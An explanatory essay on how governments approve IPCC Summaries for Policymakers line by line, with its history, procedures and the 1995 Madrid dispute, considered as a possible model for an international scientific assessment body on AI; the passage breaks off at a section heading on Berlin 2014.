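# Government approval of IPCC summaries as a model for international scientific assessment of AI

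## What the IPCC is and why it is proposed as a model for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses the science of climate change. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), founded it in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed its creation the same year. Its members are 195 governments, but scientists write its reports. According to the IPCC (2025), a full assessment appears every five to seven years and feeds directly into the international climate negotiations. Each major report opens with a short Summary for Policymakers (SPM), which governments must agree on line by line before the IPCC publishes it.

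Since 2023, several prominent people in technology and policy have called for an "IPCC for AI", a standing international body that would tell governments what AI can do and what risks it carries. Whether governments should also approve the body's text, as they do the IPCC's summaries, is a separate question, and the best-known proposal left out such approval.

### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

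A scientific assessment is a review of what experts know about a question, with a judgement of how good the evidence is and findings that decision-makers can use. Experts have written such reviews since the nineteenth century. Skodvin (2022) points out in *Origin and Design* that no large assessment before the IPCC was founded in 1988 gave governments so direct a role, and that many people then, as now, thought science should keep its distance from politics.

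The IPCC's history begins at a 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria, where an international group of scientists, attending in a personal capacity, agreed that the first half of the next century would bring a greater rise in global temperature than any in human history. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) traces what followed, partly from the recollections of those involved. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just seen through a treaty on the ozone layer and wanted one on climate. He wrote to the US Secretary of State to press for action. In July 1986 UNEP, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation, set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, each naming two experts to it.

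This purely scientific option did not work. Nobody doubted the six members' credentials, but the group had no money, no defined set of questions, and no formal duty to report to national governments or even to the governing bodies of its three sponsors. One close observer compared the six to private consultants. The ministries that would have to carry out any climate policy knew little about what the group was doing and had no say in its priorities.

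US agencies and the White House could not agree on a reply to Tolba. The Department of Energy refused to treat the Villach report as grounds for a treaty because government officials had not prepared it. Agrawala suspects the department was also offended, since it had tried with little success to promote its own ongoing assessment at Villach. The White House held that the evidence was inconclusive and did not justify expensive measures. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty but first wanted an assessment that involved governments, to settle the disputed science. As a compromise, the US recommended an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change. This would involve government officials, as the Energy Department wanted, and give the White House more time, while keeping a treaty possible for the Environmental Protection Agency and the State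 Department. The WMO's Executive Council took up the idea in mid-1987. The IPCC held its first plenary, the meeting of all member governments, in November 1988, and the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin became its chair.

Skodvin considers it likely that the United States wanted a firmer grip on the process. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* goes further, saying that the Reagan administration feared more bold statements from independent scientists like those made at a 1988 conference in Toronto, and so preferred a body under government-appointed representatives. But the Toronto conference, which called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, met a year after the WMO resolution, and Agrawala concludes that it had no role in the decision. The motive is still plausible, given what the White House was saying about the evidence in 1986.

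Bolin had a different reason for wanting governments to take part. When the climatologist Stephen Schneider doubted that another assessment was worth the effort, Bolin replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had not been involved. "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" he asked. The two motives are hard to separate, because taking part gives a distrustful government a reason to believe the result and also lets a reluctant government influence the text. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the UN climate convention, told Agrawala that the intergovernmental form had educated many officials and made them readier to negotiate. Agrawala also found that many people regarded the summaries as politically negotiated, which at times hurt their credibility.

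The "I" in IPCC stands for "Intergovernmental", though people often misread it as "International". Skodvin stresses that an international assessment brings together scientists from many countries, whereas an intergovernmental one has states as its members.

### Who does what

The member governments form the Panel. According to the IPCC, hundreds of officials and experts from ministries, agencies and research institutes meet in plenary at least once a year and decide by consensus on the budget, the scope and outline of each report, and the mandates of the author groups. Membership comes with belonging to the UN or the WMO, so a state has no formal way to leave. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was withdrawing from 66 international organisations. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*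 (2026) confirms that the IPCC was on the list. By then the United States had already mostly stopped taking part. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* records that US delegates missed both plenaries of 2025, the first absences since 1988, and that the government put forward no authors for the current round of reports. The United States had provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history and had done more than any other government to make the panel intergovernmental. It now has no say in the wording of the reports, although 55 authors from US institutions are still working on them.

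A Bureau of 34 members guides the IPCC's scientific work between plenaries. It consists of the IPCC chair and vice-chairs, the co-chairs and vice-chairs of the author groups, and the co-chairs of a task force that develops methods for counting national emissions. Governments elect the Bureau for one assessment cycle, aiming for regional balance, and the IPCC does not pay its members. Governments elected the current Bureau in Nairobi in July 2023, with Jim Skea of the United Kingdom as chair (IPCC, 2023).

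Each author belongs to one of three Working Groups, which cover the physical science (Working Group I), impacts and adaptation (II), and ways of cutting emissions (III). Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate experts and the Bureau selects among them, though the procedures of the IPCC (2013) also let it pick people it knows from their publications. For the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7), now in preparation, it chose 664 experts from 111 countries out of 3,771 nominees. Slightly more than half of those chosen come from developing countries and economies in transition. Authors volunteer their time. Before anyone drafts a summary, governments have already elected the Bureau, nominated many of the candidates, and agreed the outline that the authors fill in.

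IPCC authors read and judge the published literature but do no research of their own for the IPCC. They describe their findings in a defined vocabulary, in which "very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90 per cent. Experts and then governments review the drafts. The IPCC (2024) describes the result as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". Authors may set out how much warming different emission paths would bring and the consequences of different responses, but they do not tell governments which to choose. Under the formal principles of the IPCC (2013), reports should be "neutral with respect to policy".

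The IPCC did not have that restraint from the start. In the first cycle, Working Group III was called "Response Strategies" and chaired by a State Department official, and its mandate included legal instruments and elements of a possible treaty. The IPCC could withdraw from giving explicit advice only when governments opened separate treaty negotiations in 1991, according to *Reports* (2022), a chapter in the same Cambridge University Press volume as Skodvin's. Skodvin thinks the early arrangement may have protected the scientists, since political arguments could take place in Working Group III instead of the Working Groups on science and impacts.

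### A very long report and a very short summary

An assessment report comprises one volume from each Working Group and a Synthesis Report that draws them together. The volumes have grown with the literature. *Reports* puts the first physical-science volume, published in 1990, at around 400 pages. The 2021 volume, part of the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), has 2,391 pages in the IPCC's final edition. Lang's *IPCC Report* puts AR6 as a whole at more than 10,000 pages, ten times the length of the first assessment.

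Each volume has three parts, which governments treat differently. The page ranges in the IPCC's *How to cite this report* roughly show their relative lengths.

| Layer | Length in the 2021 physical-science volume | Who settles the wording | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for Policymakers | 30 pages | Governments, in consultation with the authors | Approve it line by line |
| Technical Summary | 112 pages | Authors | Accept it along with the full report |
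| Chapters and annexes | About 2,250 pages | Authors | Accept the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing lines |

The IPCC justifies government endorsement by saying that it underpins the report's authority. Line-by-line approval covered only the summary, little more than 1% of the pages in the 2021 volume, but the summary is what people read, so governments have the most control over the part that reaches the public. It is short and non-technical, and policymakers can quote wording that their own governments have agreed to. McSweeney (2021), writing for the climate news site Carbon Brief, called it the "most accessible and most high-profile element" of the report and noted that much of the public reaction referred to it. A writer at the climate journalism outlet Drilled questioned why reporters use the summary at all, since the Technical Summary is more clearly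 written and its authors have the final say over it.

### The call for an "IPCC for AI"

In a case study for the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA, 2023), Pearce and Mahony write that the IPCC's success prompted governments to found a similar platform for biodiversity in 2012, and they mention calls for a counterpart on antimicrobial resistance. They also warn that applying the model to another subject can go wrong if nobody first studies the IPCC's role in both climate science and climate politics.

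The call for an AI version reached a wide audience on 19 October 2023, two weeks before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what they were about to regulate. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, and Eric Schmidt had run Google. They proposed "an independent, expert-led body", the International Panel on AI Safety, to inform governments objectively about the current state of AI and make evidence-based predictions. It would find out which models exist, what they can do, who is deploying them and where they might be in three years, but it would not do primary research or propose policy. Computer scientists and researchers would staff and lead it, "rather than political appointees or diplomats". IBTimes UK's *Google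 DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon called for an IPCC-like body too.

A fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), followed on 27 October. It called for "independence from political interference", stable funding, and as little entanglement with politics as possible. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The panel would go beyond the IPCC's remit by helping to produce metrics and benchmarks where none existed. The proposal also called for companies to trust the panel with detailed unpublished information, whereas IPCC authors work mainly from published literature.

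Neither text mentions that governments approve the IPCC's summaries. Suleyman and Schmidt praised the IPCC for putting what the world knows about climate into "authoritative and independent form", which describes the chapters fairly well. It does not fit the summary, which diplomats and officials review sentence by sentence, or the Panel itself, which consists of governments. A body of experts with no diplomats in charge looks more like the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which the IPCC displaced, though it would have a broader membership and, if its founders got their way, a budget. But the Advisory Group's six members had so little influence because governments had no stake in their work. The October 27 proposal leaves that problem unsolved, listing "achieving broad international buy-in" among the issues for further discussion.

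The IPCC addressed the same problem by involving governments in the assessment, including in approving the wording of the summary. The two international assessments of AI that have appeared since, the International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, do not give governments line-by-line approval. Whether governments should approve the wording of an AI assessment depends on what they do to a text when they can hold it up, and on whether their approval gains the report anything that a good report would not get without it.

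## How governments approve a summary line by line

The 2013 version of Appendix A to the IPCC's governing principles defines three ways for member governments to endorse IPCC texts, and only one of them involves going through the wording.

"Approval" applies to the Summary for Policymakers. It means "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement", and that the summary is consistent with the facts in the full report. "Acceptance" applies to the full report. Governments agree that it gives a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of its subject, but they do not debate its lines because the volumes are too long and technical for a meeting to rewrite. The authors remain responsible for their chapters, and the cover has to describe the report as accepted "but not approved in detail". "Adoption" falls between the two. Governments endorse a text section by section, about a page at a time.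 They adopt the longer part of the Synthesis Report and the overview chapters of the IPCC's manuals on counting emissions.

The Working Group responsible for a report approves its summary in a session open to every member government, and the whole Panel must then accept the summary before it becomes an IPCC report. The Panel can note substantial disagreements but cannot change the text, because every government has already had the chance to take part in the Working Group session. The summary of a Synthesis Report goes straight to the Panel because the report belongs to no single Working Group.

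### How the practice arose

The IPCC arrived at line-by-line approval by trial and error. The fullest history, Hughes's *The Politics of Approval*, draws on interviews with participants and her observation of later sessions. Working Group I apparently proposed a short policy document, and the Bureau took up the idea in February 1989. An IPCC planning paper for the 1990 meetings let each Working Group define its own approval process. It suggested, as an example, that Working Group I might accept only changes with a sound basis in the published scientific literature.

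Working Group I's first approval session, in 1990, lasted three days and brought together authors, delegates from 35 countries, environmental groups, and representatives of the oil and coal industries. Published accounts describe it as collegial, with scientific criteria deciding what went in. One of Hughes's interviewees remembered delegates fighting over every line and sometimes every word. In this account, John Houghton, the British meteorologist who chaired the group, arrived with a 40-page text although colleagues had warned him that nothing so long would be approved. That text became a technical summary, and a shorter executive summary became the document for policymakers. The two versions are hard to reconcile, but the interviewee's would explain why later summaries had a page limit.

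The other two groups had more trouble. Their authors came from many disciplines and professions and had no shared habits for running a review, and their subjects (impacts and policy responses) were more political.

The worst meeting was in Sweden in August 1990, when Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, presented a synthesis of the three working groups' reports. The American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty. The Soviet delegation wanted caveats and a mention of possible benefits to farming. Brazil brought a new study disputing the report's account of tropical deforestation, and other developing countries refused to join a consensus document. The delegates did not approve Bolin's text. Tony Brenton, a British negotiator, later described the meeting as ending at four in the morning, a day late, with most of the delegates on the podium shouting at each other. They reached agreement only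 by combining long extracts from Working Group I's summary with a few of the less contentious conclusions of the other two working groups.

The IPCC later wrote down its rules. Principles agreed in 1991 committed the plenary and the Working Groups to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus". A 1993 text added that experts and governments should review summaries before a plenary meeting of the Working Group gave them "final line-by-line approval". The review was as important as the approval because it let governments see the findings early and arrive at the meeting with a position.

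### From first draft to plenary

The Working Group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting the summary, which its authors write while still working on the chapters. By convention, each chapter supplies two people, including at least one coordinating lead author, a scientist who heads the chapter. Co-chairs look for people who can condense a finding and defend it aloud to officials, which favours confident English speakers. Hughes calculates that 14 countries supplied 60 per cent of the summary authors in the last two completed assessment cycles, AR5 and AR6, and that the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplied 34 per cent.

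Experts review the first draft of the chapters. Governments and experts then review the second draft along with the first draft of the summary, normally for at least eight weeks. Each government sends a single set of comments on the report. Governments alone then comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.

Many of those comments concern jargon and layout, but some give the authors early notice of a dispute. China complained that the draft of the 2014 summary on cutting emissions focused on recent emissions and neglected long-term trends and emissions per person. Another reviewer, whose position Hughes associates with the developed countries, complained that it left out the growth of Asian coal consumption.

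The authors have roughly two weeks to revise the text, and they do most of the work at the venue in the last few days before the session. Delegates often receive the revised text a day, or even an hour, before the meeting opens. The co-chairs time the release carefully, because an early release gives governments time to prepare detailed objections, while a late one means the session begins with complaints that nobody has had time to read the text.

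An approval session normally lasts about five days. Delegations sit in alphabetical order, with observer organisations and authors behind them. Staff project the summary on a screen and highlight the passage under discussion. The authors responsible for that passage join the chair on the podium to explain their revisions and the evidence in the chapters. Delegates ask questions and object, and the chair presses them for specific wording. The authors then say whether the proposed wording accurately reflects the chapter. According to Hughes, most of the discussion goes into clarifying terms. Observers may speak once governments have finished.

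Progress is slow at first, partly by design. Experienced chairs let delegations have their say in the first days to earn their trust, and rely on it later, when time is short and everyone wants to finish. The meeting may still be on the opening paragraphs at the end of the second day. Governments can also delay on purpose, by intervening repeatedly or reopening passages the meeting has already settled. Most sessions run through the last night.

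When the plenary cannot agree on a passage, the chair sends it to a smaller group. A "contact group" has a scheduled time and usually two chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. A "huddle" is less formal and may take place at the side of the hall or in a corridor, with a Bureau member in charge. In these groups, delegates question the authors about the science and work out new wording with them. Some delegates phone a minister for instructions or send a photograph of the draft home. The talks are in English once the interpreters have gone off duty. The plenary can still reject the new wording.

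Governments are also most open about their reasons in these small groups. Robert Stavins, a lead author on the 2014 report, wrote that behind closed doors delegates "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances" in the climate talks. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which publishes summaries of the sessions, does not attribute remarks in these groups to countries, so the public record has the least detail about the hardest bargaining.

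### What the authors can refuse

The authors' power to reject a change has little basis in the written rules. The 1999 procedures, which the National Academies in Washington reprinted, provided only that coordinating lead authors "may be asked to provide technical assistance" in checking that the summary matched the report. The current text is firmer, saying that they "should be consulted" to ensure full consistency, but it does not give them a veto.

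In practice, authors can refuse governments' suggestions that would mislead readers or compromise "the integrity of the science", according to *Interventions made during the 58th meeting* (Fielder Cook and Carlson, 2023). Fielder Cook and Carlson represented the Quakers as observers during the approval of the latest Synthesis Report's summary. Their notes show how closely the meeting can hold the summary to the chapters. One draft sentence referred to the risks of removing carbon dioxide from the air "at very large scales". After others questioned the word "very", the Quakers found that the report on cutting emissions linked those risks only to "large scale" removal, and the word was deleted. When the Quakers asked how many people had died in floods, droughts and storms over a decade, the authors replied that they had no such total, and the summary did not include one.

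Authors find it harder to keep a finding in the summary than to keep an unsupported claim out, because a summary can omit a finding and still be consistent with the chapters, which gives them less ground to object. Fielder Cook and Carlson also followed a high-confidence finding that urgent, feasible and equitable options were already available at scale. It had appeared in an earlier draft but not in the version that went to the plenary. Several governments, mainly European, pushed to restore it, but it was still missing after several long contact-group meetings, although a similar passage remained in the longer report. Hughes writes that, beyond objecting, authors can threaten to walk out, take their names off the author list, or publish the lost material themselves, but she considers most of this symbolic.

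The IPCC's written consensus rule is less strict than it seems in approval sessions. Principle 10 of the IPCC's governing principles requires governments to try their best to agree. If the meeting judges consensus on a report to be impossible, it must explain differing views and record them on request. Scientific disagreements belong in the document itself, and disagreements over policy or procedure belong in the record of the session. Procedural decisions follow the WMO's general regulations. In a 2025 presentation, Jim Skea, the IPCC's current chair, summed up Principle 10 in the slide heading "consensus may not always be possible". He also reminded authors that they must record scientifically valid views that do not fit the consensus.

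So the rules don't give any single government a veto over a sentence. A government that refuses to agree can end up alone in a footnote, which is embarrassing. But a chair with a few hours left and a hall full of tired delegates also has strong reasons to avoid a footnote, and rewording or cutting the passage is usually quicker.

The chapters can still change after the summary is approved. Apart from grammar and minor editing, the IPCC allows only changes needed to make the chapters consistent with the approved summary, and the authors must list these in writing. For a Synthesis Report, the rules require the Panel to provisionally approve the summary first, then go through the longer report and note where it has to change. The authors revise those passages and bring them back for adoption. The rules allot five to seven working days for these steps, but the March 2023 session ran 48 hours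 over.

### Who is in the room

All 195 member governments may take part in an approval, but many stay away and most of the others say little. Hughes counted attendance from the available participant lists for Synthesis Report approvals since 1990. On average 111 governments attended, with 2.5 delegates each, and only 42 countries were at every session she counted. Of the 177 countries that came at least once, 104 (59 per cent) had a single delegate. One person cannot follow the plenary and a contact group at once, or stay alert through several nights. An experienced delegate told Hughes that three or four people are enough, "maybe five", if they have a range of expertise.

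Hughes counted how often the Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentioned each government in its summaries of the three Working Group approvals of 2021 and 2022. The European Union and its members accounted for 24 per cent of the recorded interventions, India for 15, Saudi Arabia for 11 and the United States for 9, or 59 per cent in total. She estimates that roughly 30 governments form the core of active participants. The count is a rough measure because it leaves out the contact groups and the effect of each intervention, and treats a defence of the authors' text the same as an attack on it. The three sessions also took place online. The count still shows how much the balance could shift now that the United States has stopped attending.

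Large delegations do not always speak the most. Japan has sent 15 people on average, yet it intervened far less in these sessions than India, whose delegations have averaged fewer than three. Persistence and knowledge of the procedure matter more than size. David Warrilow, who led the British delegation for two decades, had a reputation for finding wording that others could accept, and chairs regularly asked him to run contact groups. Mohammad Al Sabban, who led the Saudi delegation in the early cycles and was also his country's chief climate negotiator, was known for delaying proceedings. Three small states, Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago, together made 6 per cent of the recorded interventions, often in support of the authors. Three of the four delegates Saint Kitts and Nevis sent to the 2023 Synthesis session came from Climate Analytics, a research institute.

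Governments also differ in how well they prepare. In an IPCC survey published in 2009, 6 of 19 developing and transition countries reported that they had not done a domestic review of any product from the previous two assessments, compared with one in eight developed countries. Hughes thinks the true share among developing countries was probably much higher, since countries that did not take part in reviews were also less likely to answer the survey. For many members, then, agreeing to a summary means that they raised no objection, not necessarily that they examined the text.

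### A "discernible" influence: Madrid, 1995

The best-documented approval of a single sentence took place in Madrid at the end of November 1995. Working Group I had to settle what to tell governments about whether humans were already changing the climate. In 1990 the IPCC had expected unequivocal detection to take a decade or more. Since then, modellers had added sulphate aerosols, fine particles from burning coal and oil that have a cooling effect, to their simulations of greenhouse warming. The geographical pattern of temperature change in the models now looked more like the observed one. Ben Santer, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the lead author of Chapter 8 of the report, which assessed this evidence.

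In *Madrid 1995*, Houghton (2008), who co-chaired the meeting with the Brazilian scientist Luiz Gylvan Meira Filho, reports that 177 delegates from 96 countries attended, along with 28 scientists and 14 representatives of non-governmental organisations. One of those organisations was the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby that worked closely with the delegates of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters. In *The 1995 IPCC Report*, Edwards and the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who attended as an author, recall Saudi delegates objecting soon after the coalition's representative had passed them notes (Edwards and Schneider, 1997).

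Several governments attacked Chapter 8 as soon as Santer had presented it, and the Kenyan delegate moved to drop it from the report. The chair set up a drafting group, in which about half a dozen of the scientists worked for most of a day with delegates from more than six countries. The Kenyan, a trained scientist, took part and was somewhat hostile at first. Saudi Arabia had led the opposition but sent nobody. When Santer brought the revised text back to the plenary, the Saudis objected again, and he asked why none of them had come to the group. The head of their delegation replied that it was small. The Kenyan then said that he was his country's only delegate, that he had managed to attend, and that he now had no objection to the chapter. Schneider, who paraphrased the speech from memory, believed that it stopped a wider revolt by oil-exporting and developing countries.

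According to Hughes, Santer lost his temper in the exchange, and Al Sabban told him that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Houghton, however, remembered nobody losing their temper.

Most of the argument was about two sentences. One in the draft began "More convincing evidence" and referred to the studies of temperature patterns. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted "Some preliminary evidence", and pointed out that the draft of Chapter 8 used the word "preliminary" about those studies. Every other delegate who spoke disagreed with them. After an hour and a half, the meeting settled on "More convincing recent evidence", with a footnote recording the two countries' dissent, which they later asked to have removed. Principle 10 worked as written here, because the majority did not give way and the dissenters had the option of going on record.

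The second sentence was the conclusion on human influence. Saudi Arabia thought "balance of evidence" was far too strong. Delegates spent more than an hour trying "weight" or "preponderance" instead of "balance", "points to" or "indicates" instead of "suggests", and "appreciable", "detectable" or "measurable" to describe the influence. Very late in the evening the British delegate suggested "discernible" in place of "appreciable", and the hall applauded. In the published summary, "the balance of evidence suggests" a "discernible human influence" on the global climate. In a slightly different account for the National Center for Science Education, the historian Spencer Weart writes that "balance" was itself a concession to the Saudis, and that Bolin, who had been talking to the factions in private, made the final proposal after a word with the British delegate. In both accounts the meeting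 finished after midnight, with the conference centre about to close.

It is debatable whether governments weakened the science here. "Discernible" is more modest than "appreciable", since it means that the influence can be detected, not that it is large. That was arguably closer to the evidence, because the October draft of the chapter acknowledged that no study had yet measured the size of the human effect. The rest of the paragraph is mostly caveats. Houghton thought the final text clearer and more accurate than the draft, though as chair he was hardly neutral.

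### The dispute over Chapter 8

The argument continued after Madrid. Santer revised Chapter 8, and when the full report appeared in 1996, the Global Climate Coalition compared it with the draft of 9 October that delegates had taken to the session. The lobby group's *The IPCC* (1996), whose subtitle accused the panel of "scientific cleansing", listed the deletions. The authors had removed the chapter's concluding summary, including the statement that no study so far had positively attributed any of the observed change to human causes. They had also removed the answer "We do not know" to the question of when unambiguous attribution would be possible. The coalition acknowledged that Houghton had announced in the last minutes at Madrid that the authors would "conform" the chapters to the summary. It objected that most delegates had already left and that a Working Group had no authority to change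 rules adopted by the full IPCC.

On 12 June, Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, brought the charge to a wide audience. His *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece, *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (Seitz, 1996), accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review. He had not been in Madrid and had not contacted Santer before he wrote it.

Santer (1996) had already answered the coalition in *Revisions to Chapter 8*, where he told his fellow authors that he had made the changes in response to written comments from October and November and to the discussion in Madrid. Reviewers had criticised Chapter 8 for being the only chapter with a summary at each end, so he dropped the second summary and moved about half of its content into the body of the chapter. He replaced the passage containing "We do not know" because it conflated two questions that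 the rest of the chapter kept separate: whether a change in climate is unusual (detection) and what caused it (attribution). According to the new text, scientists disagreed about detection, and few would argue that completely unambiguous attribution had already occurred. An article based on the coalition's paper ended its quotation just before the sentence on attribution. More than four pages of the revised chapter still dealt with uncertainties.

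The IPCC's officers backed Ben Santer. In a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, Bolin, Houghton and Meira Filho (1996) wrote that the Madrid meeting had accepted the chapter on condition that its authors revise it to reflect the discussion, and that none of the 96 countries present had challenged the changes or the procedure. An earlier letter from the three had quoted the US government's own review comments, which asked that the chapters not be finalised before Madrid and that authors modify them afterwards. The newspaper cut more than half of that letter, including its explanation of the review process, and printed Santer's reply without the names of its 40 co-signatories. *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), from the American Meteorological Society and UCAR, a consortium of universities in atmospheric research, published both texts in full.

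The coalition insisted that the chapter was changed after the full Panel had accepted the report in Rome in mid-December. But Santer told Physics Today (1996) that he had revised it in two days straight after Madrid and delivered it before the Rome meeting. If so, the Panel accepted the revised version, although Edwards and Schneider confirm that nobody else had reviewed his changes.

Edwards and Schneider, one of whom had signed Santer's letter, defend the revisions but do not fully endorse the official reply. They found that the 1993 rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after its acceptance. Santer's critics were therefore wrong to call the changes a breach, and his defenders went too far when they claimed that the rules required them. Edwards and Schneider considered it decisive that no member government had ever supported the accusation. *Nature* thought the coalition's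 analysis generally false and politically motivated, but accepted that the edits might have subtly shifted the chapter towards the report's overall conclusions.

The wording of the chapter shows some sign that the negotiated summary influenced it. The October draft concluded that the results "point towards a human influence on climate". The published chapter, as *Physics Today* quotes it, finds that the evidence "now points towards a discernible human influence on global climate". A government delegate had suggested "discernible" for the summary at the end of the last evening in Madrid, and the word was then added to the scientists' text, though it did not make the chapter bolder.

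By 1999 the IPCC had closed the gap that Edwards and Schneider found. Its procedures already contained the present rule on late changes to chapters, including the written list, so revisions like those to Chapter 8 would now be recorded. Delegates must keep the summary faithful to the chapters while they negotiate it. Once they have agreed on it, the authors must bring the chapters into line with the summary, so the rule confirms the practice that the coalition had complained about.

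## What governments change in the text

Critics of line-by-line approval use "political interference" to mean at least four things. Governments may delete a finding, weaken its wording (usually by lowering the stated certainty), or add accurate qualifications that make the sentence claim less. They may also influence which findings from the chapters get into the summary. Some selection is unavoidable, because a 30-page summary has to cover 2,000 pages of chapters.

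The differences matter because authors can stop a change that contradicts their chapters far more easily than they can save a finding from deletion.

Governments' attempts to lower the stated certainty of findings have had mixed success. *The Politics of Approval* describes two from 2007. At the session on physical science, China and Saudi Arabia wanted to remove "very" from the statement that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming, or to qualify the statement. They failed, and the published summary says "very likely". Press reports said that a lead author walked out of the session on impacts two months later because Chinese and Saudi objections had lowered the certainty of a statement, though accounts of the episode differ.

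Saudi Arabia has since put more effort into adding qualifications. During the approval of the 2022 summary on cutting emissions, observers recorded seven Saudi interventions to insert the word "unabated" into sentences about reducing emissions. The word limits a statement about fossil fuels to those used without carbon capture. The new sentence may be true, but it also leaves room for an oil exporter's preferred technology, and Hughes points out that repeating such terms at every mention makes the text harder to follow.

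### Eight summaries, before and after

Most accounts of approval sessions come from participants who were pleased or upset by the result. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) instead compares the draft that governments received for written comment with the text they approved, for each of the eight summaries in the 2007 and 2013–2014 assessments (AR4 and AR5, four summaries each).

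All eight summaries had grown, by between 17 per cent (impacts, 2007) and 53 per cent (cutting emissions, 2007). The average AR4 summary went from 5,572 words to 7,270, and the average AR5 summary from 8,309 to 10,518, not counting words in figures and tables. Half of the summaries also gained figures. Half became easier to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

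A summary can lose material and still grow, however. The 2014 summary on cutting emissions lost three figures and most of a section but came out 27 per cent longer than its draft. For each summary, Mach and colleagues divided the number of words deleted by the number added. The ratio was 0.07 for the 2007 physical-science summary, or about seven words deleted for every hundred added, but 0.33 for the 2014 summary and 0.47 for the 2007 summary on impacts. Participants remembered the sessions for the last two as unusually tense. Mach and colleagues could not tell whether tension caused the deletions or whether the authors had rewritten so much before the session that delegates arrived irritated.

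They also counted the words in passages that were politically sensitive at the time.

| AR5 summary | Passage | Words in the draft sent to governments | Words in the approved text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| Physical science | Slower surface warming in recent years (the "hiatus") | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Physical science | Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 | +90% |
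| Impacts | Global economic effects | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Impacts | Box on Article 2 of the climate convention | 445 | 593 | +33% |
| Impacts | Fundamental ("transformational") change | 163 | 153 | −6% |
| Cutting emissions | Approaches to the problem, including ethics | 911 | 1,027 | +13% |
| Cutting emissions | International cooperation | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Synthesis Report | Box on Article 2 of the climate convention | 156 | 0 | Deleted |

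Governments usually respond to a sensitive finding by asking for more explanation. The passage on the "hiatus" in warming, which journalists had made much of after seeing a leaked draft, more than doubled in length. The large cuts were to material about the climate treaty itself. They affected the text on Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which sets the goal of preventing dangerous human interference with the climate, and the section on international cooperation, which assessed agreements that governments had made with each other.

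The two boxes on Article 2 complicate that pattern. Governments approved one in March 2014 after long discussion, and it grew by a third. Seven months later they could not agree on the other, and it was dropped. The subject was the same and the governments were largely the same, so Mach and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to the mood of each session and how the chairs ran it.

### Who made the changes

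Mach and colleagues counted 886 revisions between the draft and the approved version of the 2014 summary on impacts. They counted each altered phrase separately if it had its own reason, and assigned each revision up to two purposes from a list of eleven. The summary's authors had already made 598 of the revisions, about two thirds, in the version they brought to the plenary. The other 288 came during the session and accounted for 46 per cent of the added length.

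The revisions made before and during the plenary served somewhat different purposes. Half of the purposes behind the authors' changes before the session were clarity, scientific rigour or explanation. Policy relevance rose from 6 per cent of purposes before the session to 15 per cent during it, adding examples or missing concepts from 8 to 15 per cent, and shifting emphasis or balance from 12 to 17 per cent. Changing how strongly a finding was qualified, where one would expect to see any watering down of the science by governments, was about equally rare at both stages, at 5 per cent before the session and 6 per cent during it.

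These figures are the best available, but they do not show that governments account for only a third of the changes. The authors made their 598 revisions after reading governments' written comments, and often because of them. The split therefore shows when changes were made much more clearly than who wanted them. Government influence before the session may also not be even-handed. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) studies governments' comments on the draft of the 2022 summary on cutting emissions and argues that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias the text.

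Counting revisions gives a reworded phrase the same weight as a deleted conclusion. The categories record the purpose of a change but not its direction, so a revision to the "degree of qualification" may have made a finding sound firmer or weaker.

Three of the four researchers, Christopher Field, Katharine Mach and Michael Mastrandrea, had helped edit the report whose summary they coded, and Field had co-chaired the Working Group that produced it. Mach classified the changes by purpose, and Patrick Freeman, the fourth researcher, checked her work. From experience, the editors knew why the authors had changed a sentence, which an outsider could not have learned from the text, but they also had a reason to see the changes as improvements. The team chose a fairly calm case, since governments and authors deleted only 12 words of the summary for every 100 they added. The result is therefore weak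 evidence about sessions that went badly.

Field has defended the approved text as "one-hundred percent consistent with the science", in an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. He conceded that some statements had become "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements". Both remarks can be true, since a sentence can be consistent with the chapters and still be hard to understand.

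### Country groups in Berlin, April 2014

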